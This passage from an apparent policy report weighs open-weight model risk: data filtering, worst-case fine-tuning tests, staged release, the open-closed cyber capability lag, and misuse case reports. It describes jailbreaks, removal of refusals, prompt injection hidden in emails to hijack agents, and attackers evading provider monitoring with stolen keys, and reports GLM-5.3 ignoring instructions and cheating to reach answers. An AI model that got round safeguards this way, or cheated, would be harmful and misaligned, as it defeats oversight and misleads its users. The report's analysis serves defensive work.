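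The results for larger models are promising but incomplete. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the larger ones recovered less of the missing knowledge from a fixed amount of retraining. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining relative to the computing power spent on pretraining. These findings can both be true. If one model takes 100 times as much computing power to pretrain as another and 30 times as much to retrain, its retraining takes a smaller share of its pretraining computing power, but an attacker still needs 30 times as much computing power to tamper with it.

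GRAM's durability test was also mild. It used about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says that none of its production models use GRAM and perhaps none ever will. AE Studio has been more enthusiastic, telling readers of its newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, that Amodei's July post on open weights had pointed to the work as promising. Both companies stand to gain from GRAM, since it would also let a closed developer sell sensitive capabilities to approved customers.

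A similar approach may work for pictures. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes an image generator with a detachable module for unsafe concepts. Building in this separation during pretraining worked better than adding it afterwards, which matches the results for text.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues think their filter worked because dangerous biology depends partly on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model can't work out the result of a particular experiment from general reading, so removing the papers that report it meaningfully limits what the model knows.

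Hacking relies much more on everyday programming skills, such as reading code, finding errors and retrying after a failure. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do well in hacking contests, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on good approaches, which are weaknesses that have little to do with security. A developer that fixed them to sell a better coding assistant would probably also make the model better at hacking.

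Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on a wider range of coding and security exercises, without any new pretraining, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's score for exploiting them also more than doubled, which Z.AI had not intended. Filtering the pretraining text would probably have done little to prevent this, because the model gained the skill through practice.

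Roland's experiments don't show that modules would solve the problem either. The cybersecurity data came from research papers, and the experiments measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. Roland accepts that there may be no way to separate a dangerous skill cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap this much.

In biology, too, dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire scientific field seems to have a more lasting effect than filtering out a narrow topic within it, so a developer may have to remove a lot of useful knowledge along with a small amount of dangerous knowledge.

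Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for AI models trained on genomes and proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of its risky capabilities by fine-tuning it on the missing data. Nobody knows how capable an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been, so it is hard to say how much protection the filter gave.

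### Testing for the worst case

Attackers can modify an open model, so testing only the published version can badly underestimate the danger. OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could before deciding whether to release the model. For this test, Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

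OpenAI reduced its open model's refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable, which shows how little refusal training would hinder an attacker who retrained it. It then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat the closed o3 model only once, by a single point, and was about as good as other open models or slightly better. In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little risk.

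The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training. The comparison with o3 may have made it look safer than it was, because attackers can lose access to a closed model, which makes an open model of equal ability more useful to them. OpenAI also ran the study on its own product and chose the standard for passing.

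Even if each release adds little risk beyond the one before, the total can grow large, as Wallace and colleagues warn. Their study is also dated, because open models have since become far better at hacking than gpt-oss was.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. Four of the 16 open technical problems in their review concern testing, including which kinds of tampering to try and how to test thousands of derivatives at a reasonable cost.

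The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, would make worst-case tests a normal part of release. A developer would judge a model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into, then sort it into one of three zones. Models in the green zone could be released in full, those in the yellow zone would need a staged or restricted release, and those in the red zone would stay unpublished. The framework would set lower limits than for closed models because the developer can't step in after release.

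Under the framework, developers should also retest after any major change and review the combined effect of successive releases. But the framework sets no numerical limit and relies on an overall judgement about capability, likely attackers and society's defences. A company that wants to publish its model would therefore have wide discretion to place it in the green zone.

### Releasing a model in stages

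Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners shortly before releasing the weights publicly. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*.

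Two weeks is enough time to find some security flaws and warn the people responsible for the software, but not long for them to write a fix and for users to install it. It is also too short to retrain a large model on filtered data, so any safeguards Z.AI added were probably the kind that fine-tuning can remove.

The licence also requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The revenue threshold probably exempts most specialist hosts, and the requirement does not cover people who run the model themselves.

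Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the company is partly praising its own decision. Still, the delay gave defenders a head start, and Z.AI could have cancelled the release if the tests had gone badly.

A developer could extend a staged release by keeping part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest, and watch for misuse before publishing everything. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. They also considered encrypting the whole model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

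### How much protection to expect

The computing needed to retrain an open model is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such tampering can cost as little as tens of dollars. Good training data is more expensive. The WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect something similar. Filtering could therefore stop many would-be attackers who have a computer but no training in biology. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be, so the estimate of an attacker's costs could be well off.

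Only one capable group has to do that work, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else. So a filter may delay widespread misuse more than prevent it, though a delay of a year or two would still give governments time to improve their defences.

A filter also provides less protection if people can already download an equally capable model without one. The benefit is greatest when the filtered model is the best available and its competitors filter theirs too. A developer that filters alone can avoid making the problem worse, but an attacker will choose another model.

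If researchers found after a model's release that the filter had missed an important set of papers, the developer could remove those papers from the training data for its next model, but it could not fix the copies that people had already downloaded.

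## Tests of released models: capability, safeguards and the time lag

Safeguards built into open weights give limited protection, so much of the risk depends on what a released model can do and how long closed models had the same abilities first. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now test leading open models for both, mostly in hacking. A tester can safely let a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets, but a comparable test in biology is much harder to arrange.

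### Measuring the lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the time lag between closed and open models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and measured how much earlier comparable closed models had come out.

In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography. AISI rated 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years and 8 for an expert with more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, though this result is least certain at the expert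 level because it had only eight tasks. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The second test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with access to the network from the start. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

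AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines two separate estimates, four months from the short tasks and seven from the long attacks. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has few simulated networks, and because a model might stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so it has probably narrowed. AISI didn't tune the open models for its tests, so they may be slightly more capable than their results suggest.

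The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These prices are for the same number of tokens, but V4-Pro made less progress with those tokens. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28.

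These prices are for the developers' own services. Attackers who want privacy have to rent or buy servers powerful enough to run the model, and their costs could be quite different.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capabilities index and found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on it, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested older open models on its own tasks, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

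Much of the difference could come from when each count ends. AISI stops counting at the open model's release, while a figure for the current lag, like Raschka's, includes the time since then. Suppose GLM-5.3 fell just short of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The lag would be 143 days, or 4.7 months, if counted to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and 192 days, or 6.3 months, if counted to the publication of Epoch's estimate on 16 October.

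The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets a third answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months. CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the test results. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger would solve it 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). This method can compare models given different tests, but it assumes that one number can describe hacking ability. A model that builds exploits well but loses track during long attacks doesn't fit that assumption.

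CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking. Epoch's figures show the opposite pattern, with a lag of about four months in general ability and six to seven in hacking. Hacking therefore doesn't always lag more than other skills.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged more in hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain it. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a developer who trained a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a closed developer's filters can slow the spread of a skill as well as block individual requests. The effect would last only until open developers trained the skill another way, as Z.AI did by training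 GLM-5.3 on security exercises.

In its July study, AISI could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that one had. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". But the closed model that attackers now trail by five months is much more capable than the one they trailed in July, so the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same.

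### Building exploits

An attacker needs both a flaw in the software and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well AI models write exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of 16 milestones reached, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

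The table combines results from CAISI and from the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with scores from Z.AI that Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
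| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.AI |

GLM-5.2 appears twice with slightly different scores, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The top American models in the joint test averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

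Kimi K3 was further behind those models than its 32% score suggests. It did not reach the final milestone, full control of the program, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. Its points came from earlier steps, which are often of little use to an attacker without the last one. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best closed models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

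GLM-5.3 was a much larger advance. Anthropic studied it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026). In 410 attempts each to build an exploit, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12.2%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (13.7%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. If Mythos Preview is the right comparison, open models took less than five months to match the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

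Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips for China, so it gains if people see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. It also lost little by conceding that GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, because by then it had a stronger model, Mythos 5. Z.AI's own score for GLM-5.3 is close to CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. This supports Anthropic's result, but less than it seems to, because Z.AI gains if people see its model as capable.

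Testers outside both companies provide better support. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site whose summaries are written by AI agents, goes further, reporting that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

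GLM-5.3's results were less impressive in a test of longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular set it thirteen multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at building exploits but not at everything else an attack requires.

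### What the models refuse

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why a single refusal rate can mislead. CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It did so even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks also often made the model's answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without stating a criminal purpose.

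The model seems to respond more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work requested. This protects against someone who says they plan to rob a bank, but a professional attacker has no reason to reveal such a plan. It also benefits security teams, whose requests for exploits to test their own software are much like an attacker's.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both harmless and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. If SaferAI's tasks were more like ExploitBench than like CAISI's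 openly malicious requests, the two testers' headline results conflict much less than they appear to.

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on the guarded Claude models. A company testing its own product against a rival's can favour itself unintentionally, because it has probably trained its model against the attacks it knows. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 is independent evidence that Claude refuses much more, but it doesn't confirm a failure rate of zero. Other closed models have done worse. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

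Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and Le Fil IA reports that versions without them already circulate online. The rate of 64% to 100% therefore matters mainly for people who use an unmodified copy, because the stripped versions have no refusals to bypass.

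CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards when they measured capability. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but customers get the models with those safeguards on. Kimi K3 scored well behind the best American models in the joint test, but anyone can use it for hacking, while most people can't use the closed models that way. For an attacker without special access, Kimi K3 may already have been the better tool. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, although attackers can try to remove them from an open model, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

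Builders may care more about a different CAISI test, which measured whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open models but not as long as American closed models. An open model can therefore be a fairly safe base for an email assistant and still help someone write an exploit. Builders would notice problems with GLM-5.3, however. It repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as cheating to reach some of its answers.

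### The lag as a head start

The lag matters for safety because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to act before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards. AISI calls this preparation time.

Anthropic tried to use such a period with Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Participants looked for flaws in important software so that its makers could fix them, and by Anthropic's count they found more than 10,000. Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, after a two-week delay, so defenders had 143 days from the announcement until the release of an open model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

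Attackers can exploit any flaw that nobody fixes in that time. Suppose a company finds a flaw 60 days after the announcement and takes 60 days to write and test a fix, and its customers take another 30 days to install it. The fix is in place after 150 days, a week too late. Finding flaws faster shortens only the first of these stages.

The other stages quickly became the bottleneck. jixiaxue 知识库 (2026), a Chinese site that summarised Anthropic's May update on Glasswing, reports that participants were finding flaws much faster than people could fix them. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Some volunteer maintainers of open-source software asked the finders to slow down. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a better measure of the work defenders took on than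 of the protection they gained.

It is also unclear how many of those flaws defenders would have missed without Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models. If so, Glasswing's main contribution may have been to get large companies to search hard at the same time, which they could have done with weaker tools.

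Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because open-source projects such as Firefox often make the corrected code public before users receive the update, and comparing it with the old code may reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. ExploitBench measures a closely related skill, since it gives the model both the flaw and the patch.

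A software flaw that only its finders know about can go unexploited for months. Once a project publishes the fix, an attacker with an open model can start work before users can protect themselves, which shortens the time defenders have. A large backlog of fixes gives attackers more of these openings. Projects could withhold the corrected code until the update is ready or release updates sooner, though a rushed update is more likely to break something.

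The benefits of a head start also depend on who gets it. A hospital outside Glasswing can't use the restricted model to search its own systems. It has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products before it can install the updates, and much of the 143 days may pass in the meantime. Giving more defenders access would help, but it would also increase the chance that somebody leaks or misuses the model.

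### From simulated networks to real attacks

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end. The joint assessment concludes from Kimi K3's one complete attack that the model can break into small, weakly defended networks if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Many organisations have networks like that, but the test provides little evidence about whether the model could break into a bank with a good security team.

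AISI's December networks address part of this gap by including basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. On a network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

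Still, basic protections didn't stop the open model. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that it refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. At that price, an attacker can afford to fail often, provided failures don't alert anyone. In a defended network, a failed attempt might lead the security team to close the route before the next one, so how often the attacker gets noticed matters more than the success rate over many tries.

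None of these tests measures marginal risk, which depends on what attackers could do without the open model. They might jailbreak a closed model, buy stolen passwords or use older tools. If those options work well enough, a better open model adds less harm than its score suggests. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the scores can also understate the harm. In Saxe's view, most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, but they could gain a lot from an agent that helps with many tasks without a developer seeing the requests. If Saxe is right, a model can become dangerous well before it matches frontier models at building exploits, so the lag on the hardest tests is a poor guide to when that happens.

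The tests also provide little evidence about defenders who use the same open models. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The company also launched a service that uses the model to scan code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.AI has an interest in these figures, and as with Glasswing, the number of flaws found doesn't show how many the software's owners have fixed.

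Some independent evidence supports the claim that cheap open models help defenders. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at detecting one common kind of flaw. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that GLM-5.2 was far worse than Mythos at turning flaws into exploits. Open models then arguably favoured defenders, who need to find flaws but can often fix them without building an exploit. GLM-5.3 removed much of the defenders' advantage within about two months.

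Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is strongest for cloud companies and browser makers, which can protect millions of users with one update. Papadatos's is strongest for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, which may remain exposed even after someone else has fixed the flaw.

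A more fatalistic article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, and should put more effort into securing their own and companies' systems than into guardrails and export bans. The five-month lag supports preparing now, since five months is too short to replace a hospital's computers. But closed models still need guardrails, because without them defenders wouldn't have even those five months.

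## Case reports of misuse and what monitoring can see

Case reports are needed to show what attackers have done with AI models, because tests can show only what a model would let an attacker do. Most detailed reports come from developers of closed models, who can search their own records after an attack.

### How a provider watches its users

A closed provider can start with "know your customer" checks, which Casper and colleagues list among the controls that closed models allow. The checks stop careless abusers more reliably than determined ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes people who reached Claude through foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that hid their location. One criminal group had automated passing identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces.

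After a provider accepts a customer, it screens the customer's traffic with classifiers, which are programs that score requests and answers for signs of harm. Anthropic uses them to look for hacking and biological weapons work, according to an October 2026 report by Newsroom America. When a classifier flags possible harm, the provider can block the request or pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic has done with some requests since it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. If the weaker model responds, an honest customer whose request was flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a worse one, so the provider can use a more sensitive classifier.

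A classifier can't easily catch a harmful project when each request is harmless. Rewriting a news article is an ordinary task, and a French advertising agency had Claude do it thousands of times. To catch such a project, investigators have to look at the whole account and at what its owner does elsewhere. Anthropic's investigators linked about 70 supposedly independent news sites to the agency's account through their shared hosting. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, apparently for paying political clients.

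After confirming abuse, the provider bans the accounts and can warn the authorities, other companies and the victims. A banned account may be easy to replace, but the warning may do more good, because a victim who learns of a theft can change the stolen passwords.

Providers also cannot monitor what happens outside their own systems. Once an influence campaign's material is published, Anthropic depends on journalists and other platforms for information about it. It found one Russian campaign, in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

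### What happened before the bans

Anthropic's threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic picked them for being notable or new, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, taking about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management service alone. The stolen data went into a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's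 customers before Anthropic disrupted it.

Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, did more damage. They stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One suspected affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data on about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, added new detection measures and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims.

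Anthropic used its central records to find these people and reconstruct what they did, which nobody could have done if the attackers had run an open model on their own machines. But the attackers did serious harm before Anthropic found them, on a closed service it was monitoring. Anthropic sells monitored access and gains from showing that its monitoring works, so its admissions about the damage are more persuasive than its general claims of success.

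Stolen keys help explain the delay. An attacker who uses a customer's key gets free computing, and the activity looks like the customer's own. The activist deliberately mixed attack traffic with the key owners' traffic, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. Identity checks don't catch this because the customer who passed them isn't the attacker.

Reviewing logs can also be too slow to stop an attack. One of the ShinyHunters attacks went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so an investigator who read the logs the next morning would have been too late. The French agency's network needed months to build an audience, and Anthropic closed the account before the network had one. Log review therefore works much better against slow campaigns than against quick thefts. To stop quick thefts, the provider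 needs classifiers that can interrupt an attack.

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says these models' stronger safeguards greatly reduced harmful cyber work. That may be right, but attackers also had little time or opportunity to misuse them, because Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended and access to Mythos was restricted. The cases also exclude any misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

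OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes a case in which a refusal seems to have changed little. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model declined. The user later asked for help editing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's records gave it this rare view of what an abuser did next only because the user returned.

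### Does logging keep attackers away?

Saxe argues that many attackers avoided monitored services, which would make bans and refusals matter less. An attacker could open fake accounts and coax a closed model into helping, but the provider kept a record that would show the operation's methods, goals and targets to anyone who later uncovered it. Saxe thinks this risk held back criminal use of AI agents until June 2026, when attackers could get similar help from GLM-5.2 on private hardware. On this view, an open model can be more useful to a criminal than a closed one even if it is somewhat weaker.

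Key theft matters to Saxe's case because it weakens the deterrent against misusing closed models, without any open model being involved. An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose a job is worth $100,000 to a criminal who uses a closed model and $80,000 with a weaker open one, after paying for hardware. If there is a 10% chance that the provider's records expose the operation, and exposure would cost the criminal $300,000, the closed model is worth $70,000 on average and the open one is the better choice. If the criminal instead uses a stolen key, which hides who is behind the requests and cuts the cost of exposure to $100,000, the closed model is worth $90,000 on average and becomes the better choice.

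People who misuse a monitored model risk being identified. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The students had still used Claude against about fifty organisations. Another group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. At least some criminals evidently want the best model enough to accept the monitoring.

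Anthropic's cases are a poor test of deterrence, though, because they leave out anyone who avoided Claude for fear of the logs. They show that logging fails to deter some people, but not how many it does deter.

A better test would be whether attackers moved to open models after June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were soon discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks, which shows interest but not use. A commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals hadn't already taken up DeepSeek's V4 models in large numbers, and guessed that this was because large models are hard to run privately and renting them from a host brings back the monitoring. Saxe expects criminals to solve this by selling each other private access, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

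### Attacks linked to open models

The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government at first resembles the case Saxe predicted. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports findings from the Israeli security firm Dream and the *Financial Times* that up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 government systems over four days, changing tactics when an approach failed. The agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers built the system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two freely available agent frameworks.

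An agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and tasks, can work with either a closed or an open model. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that nobody has publicly identified the model behind the Taiwan attack. Paganini adds that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by passing the operation off as authorised security work. They wouldn't have needed to do this with an open model whose safeguards had been removed, so it is weak evidence that they used a closed model or an open one they hadn't modified.

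The attack may also have been less autonomous than the first accounts suggested. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mix of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas of Semgrep noted that a capable person still had to choose the target and set the goal (quoted in Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

A second attack has a clearer link to open models. In October, a suspected China-linked attacker took control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), Dream found that the attacker's systems contained a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. They also contained Anthropic's Claude Code.

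The files don't establish that one attacker used open and closed models side by side. People can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so its presence doesn't prove that Claude did any of the work. The mention of DeepSeek and Kimi also doesn't show that the attacker ran them privately. The attacker may have rented them from their developers in China, who could then have kept logs. Whether those logs would deter anyone depends on who might read them, and an attacker working for the Chinese state may worry less about a Chinese company's records than about Anthropic's.

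Google's threat researchers had described a more definite case in November 2025. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence used malware in Ukraine that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. But the malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so here too a host could have noticed the misuse.

### Lambert's reply to the warnings

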